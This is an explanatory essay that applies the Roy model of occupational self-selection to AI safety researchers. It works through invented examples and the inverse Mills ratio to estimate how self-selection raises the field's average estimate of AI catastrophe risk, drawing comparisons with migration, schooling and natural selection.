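# The Roy model of occupational self-selection applied to AI risk researchers

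## What is the Roy model, and what does it say about who works on AI risk?

The Roy model describes how people sort themselves between occupations. The economist A. D. Roy published it in 1951 in a paper on the distribution of earnings. People choose their work partly based on what they are good at and what they expect to get from it, so the members of an occupation differ systematically from the people who could have joined it but did not.

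The safety field (the people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI, in companies, non-profits, universities or government) is an occupation of this kind. Its members tend to think AI is more dangerous than other AI researchers do. According to the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in AI safety and governance surveyed by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett were more concerned on average than respondents to earlier surveys of AI experts. Many of them presumably entered the field because they were already worried. It is harder to say how much of the field's high average comes from this self-selection. If nearly all of it does, we learn little from the average beyond what researchers in general already believe. If only a small part does, the gap needs another explanation, such as evidence that safety researchers have studied and others have not.

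Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive raised a similar difficulty earlier. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analysed a collection of these forecasts. The median forecaster working on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to take up the specialty, but AI Impacts found it hard to rule out that the specialists knew more.

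### Roy's hunters and fishers

Roy asked what happens to earnings when people choose their occupation on purpose. His contemporaries treated the distribution of incomes as arbitrary, "developed by the process of historical accident", a phrase that *Self-selection* (Williams, 2015) quotes from Roy's paper. Roy used no mathematical notation. His example was an economy with two occupations, hunting rabbits and catching fish. Nobody can do both, and each person takes whichever pays them more.

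Four villagers with invented incomes are enough to show how it works:

| Villager | Income from fishing | Income from hunting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 50 | fishing |
| Ben | 60 | 45 | fishing |
| Clara | 30 | 40 | hunting |
| David | 10 | 35 | hunting |

Anna would be the best at either job, and she fishes. David would be the worst at either, and he hunts because he is less bad at it. The two fishers earn 75 on average and the two hunters 37.5, but most of the gap comes from who does which job. If all four fished, they would average 47.5, and if all four hunted, they would average 42.5. Clara, who hunts, would lose 10 by taking up fishing. Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that before Roy, economists presumed that the difference in average pay between two occupations was what a worker would gain by switching.

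Better sampling does not cure the problem. Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes A Good Fisherman?*, imagine an analyst who draws a perfectly representative sample of villagers, notes their height, weight and income, and tries to work out what makes a good fisher. The answer will probably still be biased, because the analyst never sees what the hunters would have earned from fishing. The same goes for the safety field. A survey that reached every safety researcher and got an honest answer from each would still be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. (Surveys also suffer when the people who find the subject silly throw the questionnaire away, but that is a separate fault, and a higher response rate would reduce it.)

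In the table, Anna is the best hunter in the village, but she fishes. Taber (2015), in *The Roy Model*, explains that whether the best hunters hunt depends on how widely each skill varies and how closely the two are correlated. Fishing incomes in the table run from 10 to 90 and hunting incomes only from 35 to 50, so talent earns much more in fishing, and the most talented villagers fish. Suppose the hunting column were reversed, so that Anna would earn 35 from hunting and David 50. Anna and Ben would still fish, and Clara and David would still hunt, but the hunters would now be the best hunters in the village. This would happen because good fishers would now be bad hunters, even though each skill would vary as much as before.

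Taber derives the general rule for the case in which the logarithms of the two skills follow the normal curve, the familiar bell shape. Write V(F) and V(H) for the variance of fishing and hunting skill, which measures how much each differs between people, and C for their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Fishers are better than average at fishing if V(F) is larger than C, and hunters are better than average at hunting if V(H) is larger than C. Adding the two margins gives

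(V(F) − C) + (V(H) − C) = V(F) + V(H) − 2C,

which is the variance of the difference between the two skills. A variance cannot be negative, so unless that difference is the same for everyone, at least one occupation ends up with people who are better than average at it. Sometimes only one does, as in the table.

### From fishing to migration, schooling and medicine

George Borjas gave the model its standard equations in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987). He wrote a person's log earnings in each of two countries as an average plus a personal deviation, and assumed that the deviations are normally distributed and that people move when the gain in earnings exceeds the cost of moving. In his version, migrants can come from the top or the bottom of their home country's earnings distribution, whereas earlier work had suggested that economic migrants are generally the more able.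 Which group moves depends on how unequal pay is in each country and how closely the skills rewarded in one country are related to those rewarded in the other.

The evidence from migration is mixed. Williams describes a study by Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson of Norwegians who left for the United States between 1850 and 1913, when American borders were open and Norwegian incomes were more unequal than American ones. The model therefore predicts that migrants came disproportionately from the lower end of the Norwegian income distribution. This was true of men from the towns, but the results for men from the countryside were unclear.

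Schooling fits the model better. In *Education and Self Selection*, Willis and Rosen (1978) treated going to college as a choice between kinds of work that need different talents. Verbal ability, for example, matters more to a lawyer than to a plumber, and mechanical ability matters less. They found that people who stopped after high school would have earned less as college graduates than similar people who went to college. The graduates would have earned less than the high school group if they had also stopped after high school. This is the same pattern as in the village example with the hunting column reversed.

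Chandra and Staiger applied the model to heart attacks, which doctors can treat with surgery or drugs. Doctors pick whichever they expect to serve the patient better, so the patients who have surgery are not a random sample. French and Taber (2010), in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market*, list other decisions with the same structure, including whether to join a union, train or marry. They also note that Roy's own conclusions about earnings hold when the logarithms of skills are normally distributed. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of these conclusions also hold under a somewhat looser assumption. The shape of the distribution also matters for beliefs about AI.

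### The choice to work on AI safety

Roy's villagers know what they would catch. *Overview* (Heckman, 2023) sets out a more general form of the model, in which people use the information they have to choose the option with the best expected outcome after costs, and may later regret their choice. The outcome need not be a wage. This more general form can include people's beliefs about AI and their concern for others.

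The two occupations are now the safety field and the best job a person could have outside it, such as building more capable models at a technology company. The people choosing between them form the reference population, which is everyone who could plausibly have entered the safety field, whether or not they did. Machine-learning researchers are one example. Four of these people's traits affect the choice.

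- The risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.
- Comparative advantage is how much better a person is at safety work than at other work, relative to how others compare.
- Long-term concern is how much weight a person gives to the welfare of future generations when choosing what to do.
- Outside pay is what a person could earn in the best job outside the safety field.

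A person enters when the entry index, a weighted sum of the four, is high enough. High values of the first three make entry more likely, and high outside pay makes it less likely.

Belief in the risk is therefore one of several reasons to enter the field, and people can enter without much of it. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% may well join if they have a rare talent for working out what goes on inside neural networks and no better offer. Another who puts it at 40% but has no particular gift for safety research may stay in a lucrative job designing chips. Roy's question about the hunters becomes whether the most worried people work on safety. Some will, but others, like Anna, will have jobs that suit them better.

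In an older application of the model, Willis and Rosen had data on what students later earned, and they assumed that the students had forecast it correctly on average. Nobody can yet compare estimates of AI risk with the outcome. The model can explain why the safety field and the reference population hold different beliefs, but it can't show which group is closer to the truth.

### Log-odds, spread and correlation

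Measuring that gap by averaging people's risk estimates is awkward, because equal steps in percentage points do not mean equal changes of opinion. Going from 1% to 2% doubles a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

Log-odds deal with this. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An estimate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94, and an estimate of 50% means even odds and log-odds of 0. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by 0.04.

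The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. If the men of a town average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man of 182 cm is one standard deviation above the average. Heights roughly follow the normal curve, in which about 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% are within two. In this town, one man in a hundred would be taller than about 191 cm.

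Correlation measures how closely two traits go together, from −1 (as one rises, the other falls in a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). The essay *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of height and skill at basketball. Their correlation is positive but below 1 because strength, agility and coordination also matter, so the tallest player need not be the best. A person's risk estimate is related to entering the safety field in roughly the same way that height is related to skill at basketball.

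### An illustrative baseline

Suppose that the reference population has an average risk estimate of 5%, that its estimates follow a normal curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that 1% of it enters the safety field. These figures are an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic concrete. They are not an estimate of what AI researchers believe or of how many of them work on safety. They give the following spread of opinion:

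| Position in the reference population | Log-odds | Risk estimate | Share of people above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | −5.94 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 1 below | −4.44 | 1.2% | 84% |
| Average | −2.94 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 above | −1.44 | 19% | 16% |
| 2 above | 0.06 | 51% | 2% |

The 5% baseline is the median estimate, and also the average if estimates are averaged in log-odds and converted back to a percentage. The plain average of the percentages would be about 10%, because a few very high estimates pull it up. Anyone comparing the baseline with a published survey has to check which average the survey used.

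In a reference population of 100,000, the safety field would have 1,000 members, and about 2,500 people would put the risk above 50%. Even if the field consisted entirely of these very worried people, some 1,500 of them would be working elsewhere. Leaving out the 1% who work in safety lowers the average risk estimate by only 1/99 of the gap between their average and the whole population's, so a survey of researchers outside the field comes close to describing the whole reference population.

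If belief alone decided who entered, the field would consist of the 1,000 people with the highest risk estimates, and the lowest of those estimates would be about 63%. Many actual safety researchers give much lower figures, so under the baseline assumptions the other traits must play a substantial part in who enters. The more those traits matter, the closer the field's average estimate is to 5%, unless people with those traits also tend to have high risk estimates.

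## What does a person weigh when choosing between AI safety work and another job?

In Roy's original model, pay alone decides. If a person could earn W(S) in the safety field and W(O) in the best job outside it, they enter when

W(S) > W(O).

Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, also writes the rule in logarithms, so that a person enters when ln W(S) − ln W(O) is positive. This doesn't change anyone's choice, because the larger wage has the larger logarithm. In this simplest version, joining an occupation costs nothing and people know what they would earn in each.

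The rule fits the safety field badly. Technology companies pay leading AI researchers enormous sums. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. If people chose jobs by pay alone, the safety field would consist of those who could not earn more elsewhere, such as a philosopher whose alternative was a badly paid teaching post. Beliefs about AI would not affect the choice, so the field's average risk estimate would differ from that of the reference population only if the people for whom safety work paid best happened to hold unusual views.

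### Satisfactions and costs other than pay

The generalised Roy model adds everything else that a person gains or loses by entering. Heckman defines the net benefit as

W(S) − W(O) − C,

where C is the cost of entering, and people enter when they expect the net benefit to be positive. C includes retraining or moving house, and it is negative for someone who finds the work satisfying. A person who could earn $150,000 in safety and $200,000 elsewhere will enter if the work itself is worth more than $50,000 a year to them. In both models people pick the option with the highest utility, as Kim (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Semiparametric Multilayered Sample Selection Models*, points out. Roy's original is the case in which utility is just the wage.

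Economists also use an intermediate version, the extended Roy model, in which the non-money part depends only on characteristics recorded in the data. D'Haultfœuille and Maurel (2012), in *Inference on an Extended Roy Model*, applied it to French school-leavers in the 1990s. They estimated that 10% of those who went on to higher education expected to lose money by it. Without non-money factors, attendance would have fallen from 83.1% to 72%. That drop is eight times their estimate for a permanent 10% cut in graduates' earnings. Non-money factors probably matter at least as much in the choice to join AI safety, which many people enter to prevent a catastrophe. Studying that choice requires the generalised version, because no survey records everything that draws people to the field.

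### Accepting less pay for work one values

Economists call the extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks a compensating differential. Conversely, an employer that offers something workers value can pay them less.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) looked at whether biologists accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists is misleading, because the ablest tend to get both more money and more freedom to publish. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $100,000 in a job that lets her publish or $110,000 in one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist could earn $70,000 or $80,000. If only the strong one takes the job with publishing, publishing seems to go with $20,000 more pay, even though each of them would earn $10,000 less in a job that allowed it.

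Stern avoided this problem by comparing several offers to the same person. The sample was 164 offers to 66 biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*). For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid more when compared across people, but they paid less than the same person's other offers, even when Stern left out academic jobs. Sanders and Schneier put the discount at roughly 20% for industry jobs that allow publication.

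The sample was small, and the method assumes that all the offers were equally serious and that science-friendly employers did not differ in other ways that affect pay. The discount may also understate how much scientists value publishing. In Stern's model, a firm that takes part in open science may do better research and share some of the gain with its staff. If publishing is worth $15,000 to a scientist and the firm passes on $5,000 of extra profit, the salary is only $10,000 lower.

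An average discount also hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay. People who cared more about contributing to society wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publishing, while those who cared more about money wanted less. Something similar presumably holds for safety work. The pay gap between safety jobs and other jobs would then reflect the pay needed to attract the last few people required, and the most worried researchers might have accepted much less pay.

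### From a product to a weighted sum

The main non-money reason to do safety work is the chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe. Its value to a person depends on three quantities:

- p, their risk estimate
- k, their own contribution, which is the share of the risk they expect to remove with a year's work, in millionths
- v, their concern, which is the pay they would give up to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million

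Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects to remove 10 millionths of it would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If that is worth $40,000 to them, they will enter as long as they give up less than $40,000 a year. In general, with g for the pay given up, a person enters when

p × k × v > g.

The three quantities are multiplied because if any one of them is zero, a person sees no value in trying to reduce the risk. This applies to a very capable researcher who thinks the risk is zero, and to one who fears the risk greatly but expects to achieve nothing.

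Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p + ln k + ln v − ln g > 0.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses the same step. It multiplies the scale of a problem by how solvable and how neglected it is, and puts each factor on a logarithmic scale so that readers can add the scores. The framework compares problems for a given person, whereas the entry index compares people facing the same problem.

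Two adjustments turn the sum into the entry index. First, outside pay replaces g, the pay given up. This works if the safety field pays everyone 60% of what they could earn outside, because g is then always 40% of outside pay. Second, the constant ln 0.4 moves to the other side of the inequality, into a threshold T, along with anything else that is the same for everyone.

The index also adjusts for general ability by counting a person's contribution and outside pay relative to those of people with the same general ability. Someone twice as good as a colleague at everything would remove twice as much risk but also give up twice as much pay. These changes cancel, since one adds ln 2 to the sum and the other subtracts it, so general ability does not push people either way. Comparative advantage pushes people toward safety work when they are better at it than their other work would suggest.

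The result is

entry index = a × risk estimate + b × comparative advantage + c × long-term concern − d × outside pay + u,

with every trait in logarithms. The weights are a, b, c and d, and u stands for everything unobserved. A person enters when the index exceeds T. In the illustrative baseline, T is set so that 1% of the reference population exceeds it.

If people follow the product exactly, the weights on p, k, v and g are all 1, so doubling the risk estimate has the same effect as halving the pay given up. People's actual weights may differ. For example, someone who finds a 10% risk hardly more alarming than a 5% risk gives the risk estimate a weight below 1.

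Even with equal weights, the traits that vary most account for most of the differences in people's choices. Measuring each trait in its own standard deviations multiplies its weight by its spread. The baseline spread of risk estimates is 1.5. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If "top" means two standard deviations above the median, the spread of ln k is between 1.2 and 2.3, although part of that is general ability, which cancels out. If outside pay doubles with each standard deviation, the spread of its logarithm is 0.7. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that comparative advantage could matter about as much as belief in the risk.

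### Three researchers

Suppose that three researchers have the same general ability and the following traits (the numbers are invented):

| | Elena | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the risk removed per year, in millionths | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Value of lowering the probability by one in a million | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of entering | $80,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
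| Pay given up per year | $60,000 | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| ln p + ln k + ln v − ln g, with money in thousands | 0.29 | −1.32 | 0.41 |
| Choice | enters | stays out | enters |

Elena and Farid agree about the risk and care equally about preventing it. Farid stays out of safety work because he would be half as useful as Elena and would give up two and a half times as much money. He would enter only if his risk estimate rose above 75%. Grace estimates the risk at 3% but enters because she is exceptionally well suited to the work and gives up little. She would enter at any estimate above 2%.

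The two who enter have an average estimate of 11.5%, well below Farid's 20%.

### Logarithms and log-odds

The derivation uses the logarithm of the risk estimate p, but the baseline describes the spread of estimates in log-odds. The log-odds equal ln p − ln(1−p), so they differ from ln p by −ln(1−p), which is tiny when p is small.

| Risk estimate | ln p | Log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
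| 1% | −4.61 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 5% | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.05 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −1.39 | 0.22 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.20 | 2.30 |

Using log-odds in the index therefore works well for risk estimates up to about 20% and badly above 50%. Raising a person's estimate from 50% to 90% makes safety work 1.8 times as valuable to them, but it multiplies the odds by nine. If log-odds replaced ln p and everything else stayed the same, Farid would enter once he put the risk at 43%, instead of 75%. Only about 2.5% of the baseline population puts the risk above 50%, but these people are especially likely to enter, so the error matters more for the safety field than for researchers in general.

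### Measuring the traits

The risk estimate is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask for it in a survey. The question has to define a catastrophe and set a time frame, or two people with the same beliefs may give different numbers.

Comparative advantage is the hardest factor to measure. Reviewers could grade two pieces of work by each person, one on safety and one on an ordinary machine-learning problem, without knowing who wrote them. The gap between the two grades could then be compared with the same gap for other people. It is easier to ask people how well suited they are, as 80,000 Hours does with a score for personal fit from 0 to 4. But 80,000 Hours warns that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a new problem, so researchers outside the safety field will tend to rate themselves too low. Even so, people choose based on what they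 believe about their talents, so a mistaken self-assessment may predict who enters the field better than an accurate grade.

A survey can measure concern for the long term by asking people to make trade-offs, for example how many lives saved a hundred years from now would be as good as one life saved today. Respondents give up nothing by answering, so it would help to compare their answers with what they do, such as whether they donate to causes that mainly benefit future generations.

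A competing offer shows what someone could earn elsewhere, as it did for Stern's biologists. For researchers who never applied for another job, one would have to estimate this from the salaries of similar people. The relevant figure is also pay over a whole career, because some people accept a lower salary now expecting the job to lead to a better-paid one. Sauermann and Roach make this point in *The Price of Silence* about scientists who publish to advance their careers.

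The same study suggests a direct way to measure the value a person places on entering safety work. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in their publishing opportunities. One could ask machine-learning researchers for the lowest salary they would accept in a safety job and in an otherwise identical job improving a commercial product. The difference between the two salaries would measure how much each researcher values safety work, including any pleasure they take in the research.

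### Everything else that affects the choice

The fifth term, u, covers whatever the four traits leave out, such as where the jobs are, whether a person has friends in the field and how much they enjoy the research.

Such things have a money value too. If Elena would pay $20,000 a year for the pleasure of doing safety research, she in effect gives up only $40,000, and her index rises by 0.41. Someone otherwise like her who takes no special pleasure in the research, and who would need $25,000 a year to make up for leaving their home city, in effect gives up $85,000. That is more than the $80,000 they would gain, so they stay out. Nothing in the four traits distinguishes these two people. (Someone who would enjoy the work so much that they in effect give up nothing enters whatever they think of the risk, and the logarithm of g then has no meaning.)

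If u is unrelated to people's beliefs about AI, more variation in u makes a person's risk estimate a weaker predictor of whether they will enter the field, and makes the average shift smaller. But some parts of u probably are related to those beliefs. People with friends in the safety field are likely to have heard more of the arguments that AI is dangerous, and may also find it easier to get a job there.

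### Beliefs about tractability, and concern for people now alive

A person's own contribution, k, depends on both skill and tractability, meaning how far additional work would reduce the risk. Of two equally talented researchers who both put the risk at 50%, one may think a few more good papers could make a real difference, while the other thinks nobody has any idea how to solve the problem. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of an enormous and neglected problem that many scientists avoid because they think it is too hard. Some of the people most worried about AI may stay out of the safety field for the same reason.

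The size of the field also matters. 80,000 Hours thinks the returns to working on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, doubling the field halves what an additional person achieves and lowers everyone's index by 0.69.

Beliefs about risk and tractability may also be linked. The blog post *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* warns that estimating such factors separately and then combining them gives the wrong result if they are correlated. Suppose Elena thinks two cases equally likely. In one, the risk is 10% and she would remove 15 millionths of it. In the other, the risk is 30%, but the problem is so hard that she would remove only 5 millionths. Her averages are still 20% and 10 millionths, which multiply to a reduction of 2 in a million. But the actual reduction would be 1.5 in a million in either case, so entering is worth $60,000 to her,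 exactly the pay she would give up.

The rule also doesn't specify whose welfare a person considers. 80,000 Hours judges the scale of a problem mainly by what it means for future generations, but notes that people with other values can define scale differently. Concern for people now alive can be enough. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, about eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Elena's $40,000 comes to $5 per life, which someone with no interest in future generations could easily accept, provided they expected the catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive.

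Concern for future generations adds to this motive, though the addition may be relatively small. If Elena's $40,000 came entirely from concern for the living and she valued future generations at a further $10,000, her index would rise by 0.22, as much as if her risk estimate had gone from 20% to 25%.

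## How far does selection on several traits move the average risk estimate?

The average shift is the average risk estimate of the people who enter the safety field minus that of the reference population. If the traits follow the normal curve, it is the product of two numbers:

average shift = ρ × λ.

The index correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the risk estimate and the entry index in the reference population. It depends on each trait's weight in the index and on which traits are correlated. The selection intensity, λ, is how far the entrants' average on that index is above the population average, in standard deviations, and it depends only on the share of people who enter.

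### The index correlation

The formula needs every trait on the same scale. Standardising a trait means subtracting the population's average from each person's value and dividing by the standard deviation. Elena, who put the risk at 20%, has log-odds of −1.386, so under the baseline assumptions her standardised risk estimate is (−1.386 + 2.944)/1.5 = 1.04, or about one standard deviation above average. High outside pay keeps people out of the field, so its sign is reversed to give all four traits positive weights. A high score on that trait therefore means low outside pay.

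From here on, w stands for the whole list of weights. The subscript b, for belief, marks the risk estimate, so w_b is the weight on the risk estimate. R is the table of correlations between the traits in the reference population. Suppose that the only traits that go together are the risk estimate and long-term concern, with a correlation of 0.4. R is then:

| | Risk estimate | Comparative advantage | Long-term concern | Low outside pay |
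|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Comparative advantage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term concern | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low outside pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The index correlation is

ρ = (Rw)_b / √(w′Rw).

The numerator is the sum of the entries in the risk estimate's row, each multiplied by the weight of the trait in its column. If all four weights are 1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4, which is the covariance between the risk estimate and the entry index. The other three rows give 1, 1.4 and 1.

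The variance of the entry index is w′Rw, where the prime means that the list of weights is written as a row. It is the sum of the four row totals, each multiplied by the weight of its own trait, which gives 1.4 + 1 + 1.4 + 1 = 4.8. The square root, 2.19, is the standard deviation of the index. Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives ρ = 1.4/2.19 = 0.64. The denominator also includes the standard deviation of the risk estimate, which is 1 because the estimate has been standardised.

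### Why the shift is ρ times λ

Let t be a person's entry index, also standardised. Their risk estimate can be split into two pieces:

standardised risk estimate = ρt + remainder.

The remainder is the part of the risk estimate that the index does not predict. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with t, because ρt is the best straight-line prediction. If the traits are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows the normal curve, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder also averages zero among entrants. Their average risk estimate is then ρλ, where λ is their average t.

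To find λ, let z be the entry threshold in standard deviations of the index. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) for the share of people below it. The share who enter is then 1 − Φ(z). The slope of the curve at any point t is −tφ(t), so adding up tφ(t) over everyone above z gives exactly φ(z). Dividing by the share who enter gives their average:

λ = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

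| Share entering | z | φ(z) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.175 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.103 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.0267 | 2.67 |

λ rises slowly as the field gets smaller. If only one person in a thousand entered, it would be 3.37.

With a 1% share, the average shift in the example above is 0.64 × 2.67 = 1.70 standard deviations. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so λ is the largest shift that any set of weights could produce.

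Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Williams derives the same result for Borjas's migrants, whose average log earnings at home differ from the home country's average by ρλ standard deviations. Here ρ is the correlation between a person's earnings at home and their gain from moving.

Plant and animal breeders also use the formula. They score each candidate on a weighted sum of traits such as yield and size, and keep the best. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reviews this method and gives the expected change in each trait as the selection intensity times the trait's covariance with the index, divided by the standard deviation of the index. Breeders count only the genetic part of a trait, because only that part reaches the next generation, whereas people who enter a career bring their whole risk estimate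 with them. Breeders also pick the weights to suit their goals, while the weights in the entry index describe how people choose careers.

One condition that Cerón-Rojas and Crossa list is that breeders discard every candidate below the cut-off. The entry index meets this condition by construction because it includes the unobserved term u, which is one more trait in the formula with its own weight. Anyone who enters despite a low score on the other four traits must therefore have a high u.

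### Direct and indirect shift

The numerator of ρ contains the weight on the risk estimate itself, plus the weight on every other trait times that trait's correlation with the risk estimate. The average shift therefore has two parts:

- direct shift = λ × w_b / √(w′Rw)
- indirect shift = λ × (the sum of w_j × r_j over the other traits) / √(w′Rw)

Here w_j is the weight on another trait and r_j is its correlation with the risk estimate. In the example, the direct shift is 2.67/2.19 = 1.22 standard deviations. The indirect shift is 0.4 times as large, or 0.49. People who care about the distant future are more likely to enter and also tend to be more worried about AI, so their entry raises the field's average risk estimate more than selection on worry alone would.

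*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) made the same split for natural selection. Before then, according to Svensson's *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023), field biologists had usually measured selection on one trait at a time. That method cannot show whether large animals survive because of their size or because of another trait that tends to accompany it. Lande and Arnold instead regressed survival on all the measured traits at once, so that each coefficient gives the effect of one trait with the others held fixed.

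Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, reproduces the results of one of their examples, a set of 94 stink bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. The survivors' thoraxes were only 0.06 standard deviations smaller than average, even though the direct effect of a large thorax was strongly positive, at 0.58. Large thoraxes went with long wings (a correlation of 0.71), and long wings were a serious disadvantage, with a direct effect of −0.74. The wings therefore contributed 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53 to the change in thorax size, and the two other measured traits contributed about −0.12. Adding these to the direct effect of 0.58 gives −0.07, which matches the observed −0.06 apart from rounding.

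The correspondence with career choice is exact if the traits are jointly normal. If we ran Lande and Arnold's regression on the reference population, with entry into the safety field in place of survival, the coefficient on the risk estimate would equal the direct shift. The other coefficients would be proportional to the weights on their traits.

The direct part shows how entry would change if people's risk estimates changed. If a persuasive book raised a person's risk estimate and left their other traits alone, it would affect their decision to enter only through w_b. A field can have a high average risk estimate even if w_b is zero, and in that case the book would recruit nobody.

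The split depends on which traits the survey includes. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that Lande and Arnold's approach is limited to the traits a study measures. If people enter partly because of long-term concern and a survey does not ask about it, the coefficient on the risk estimate will include some of that concern's effect. Svensson also describes a long dispute over whether such regressions can identify causes at all. In the safety field, long-term concern might lead people to read about AI and become worried, or worry about AI might lead them to think more about future generations. Either would produce a correlation of 0.4 and the same split.

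### Five cases

The table applies the formula to five invented sets of weights and correlations. In each case, 1% of the reference population enters and u is left out. Shifts are in standard deviations, and correlations not listed are zero.

| What decides entry | ρ | Direct shift | Indirect shift | Average shift | Entrants' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate alone | 1.00 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 74% |
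| Four traits with equal weights | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 28% |
| Four traits with equal weights; risk estimate and long-term concern correlated at 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.70 | 40% |
| The other three traits with equal weights, none on the risk estimate; same correlation of 0.4 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 12% |
| Comparative advantage with weight 1 and risk estimate with weight 0.3, correlated at −0.5 | −0.23 | 0.90 | −1.50 | −0.60 | 2% |

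Multiplying a shift by the baseline standard deviation of 1.5 and adding the result to the baseline log-odds gives the new log-odds, which then convert to a probability. For four equal, unrelated traits, 1.333 × 1.5 = 1.999, and −2.944 + 1.999 = −0.945, which is a probability of 28%.

If belief alone decides who joins, the field's average risk estimate is 74%, the highest that any set of weights can produce with this baseline. If surveys found an average of 85%, either the baseline would be wrong or something other than selection would be raising the average, such as people becoming more worried after they join.

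Adding three unrelated traits of equal weight cuts the shift in half. With n such traits, counting the risk estimate, ρ is 1/√n, so the shift falls slowly as traits are added. Even if a person's risk estimate is a minor influence on their career, one of nine, the shift is still a third of its maximum and entrants average 17%, more than three times the population average.

The correlation of 0.4 between the risk estimate and long-term concern raises the entrants' average from 28% to 40%. It also slightly reduces the direct shift, from 1.33 to 1.22. The index varies more between people when the two traits are positively correlated, so a given difference in risk estimate moves a person less far up the ranking.

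When nobody takes the risk into account, the entrants' risk estimates still average 12%, more than double the baseline. Entrants join because they are well suited to the work, care about the future and would earn little elsewhere, and people who care about the future tend to be more worried. *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, in Biology LibreTexts, describes a similar effect in a population of Darwin's finches. Of 634 birds measured in 1976, only 15% survived to the following year, and the survivors had longer bills than average. The direct effect of a long bill was slightly negative (−0.14), but long-billed birds also tended to be heavy and to have deep bills, and both traits helped them survive (direct effects of 0.48 and 0.53).

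The same page describes an experiment in which the direct weight was zero by design. Over ten generations, a researcher bred some lines of stalk-eyed flies from the males with the longest eye-stalks for their body size and other lines from the males with the shortest. He picked the females at random. By the end, the males' ratio of eye-stalk to body length was 1.29 in the long-stalked lines and 1.14 in the short-stalked ones. The females' ratios also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, because some of the same genes affect both sexes.

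The last row of the table shows the same pattern as the stink bugs' thoraxes. A higher risk estimate makes a person more likely to enter, yet the entrants are less worried than average and put the risk at only 2%. This happens because comparative advantage has much more weight than belief, and the people best suited to safety work tend to think the risk is low. Such a correlation could arise if the work required deep experience with building neural networks and most people with that experience were sceptics. With these weights, the shift is negative whenever the correlation is below −0.3. If the two traits had equal weights and no others mattered, no correlation could make the shift negative.

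Selection must shift at least one trait in the direction of its weight, because the sum of the traits' shifts, each multiplied by its weight, is always λ√(w′Rw), which is positive. In the last row that trait is comparative advantage, on which the entrants are 2.55 standard deviations above average. Borjas's model of migration has a similar limit. Williams explains that migrants can be above average in both countries, below average in both, or below average at home and above average abroad. They cannot be above average at home and below average abroad, because this would require a correlation greater than 1.

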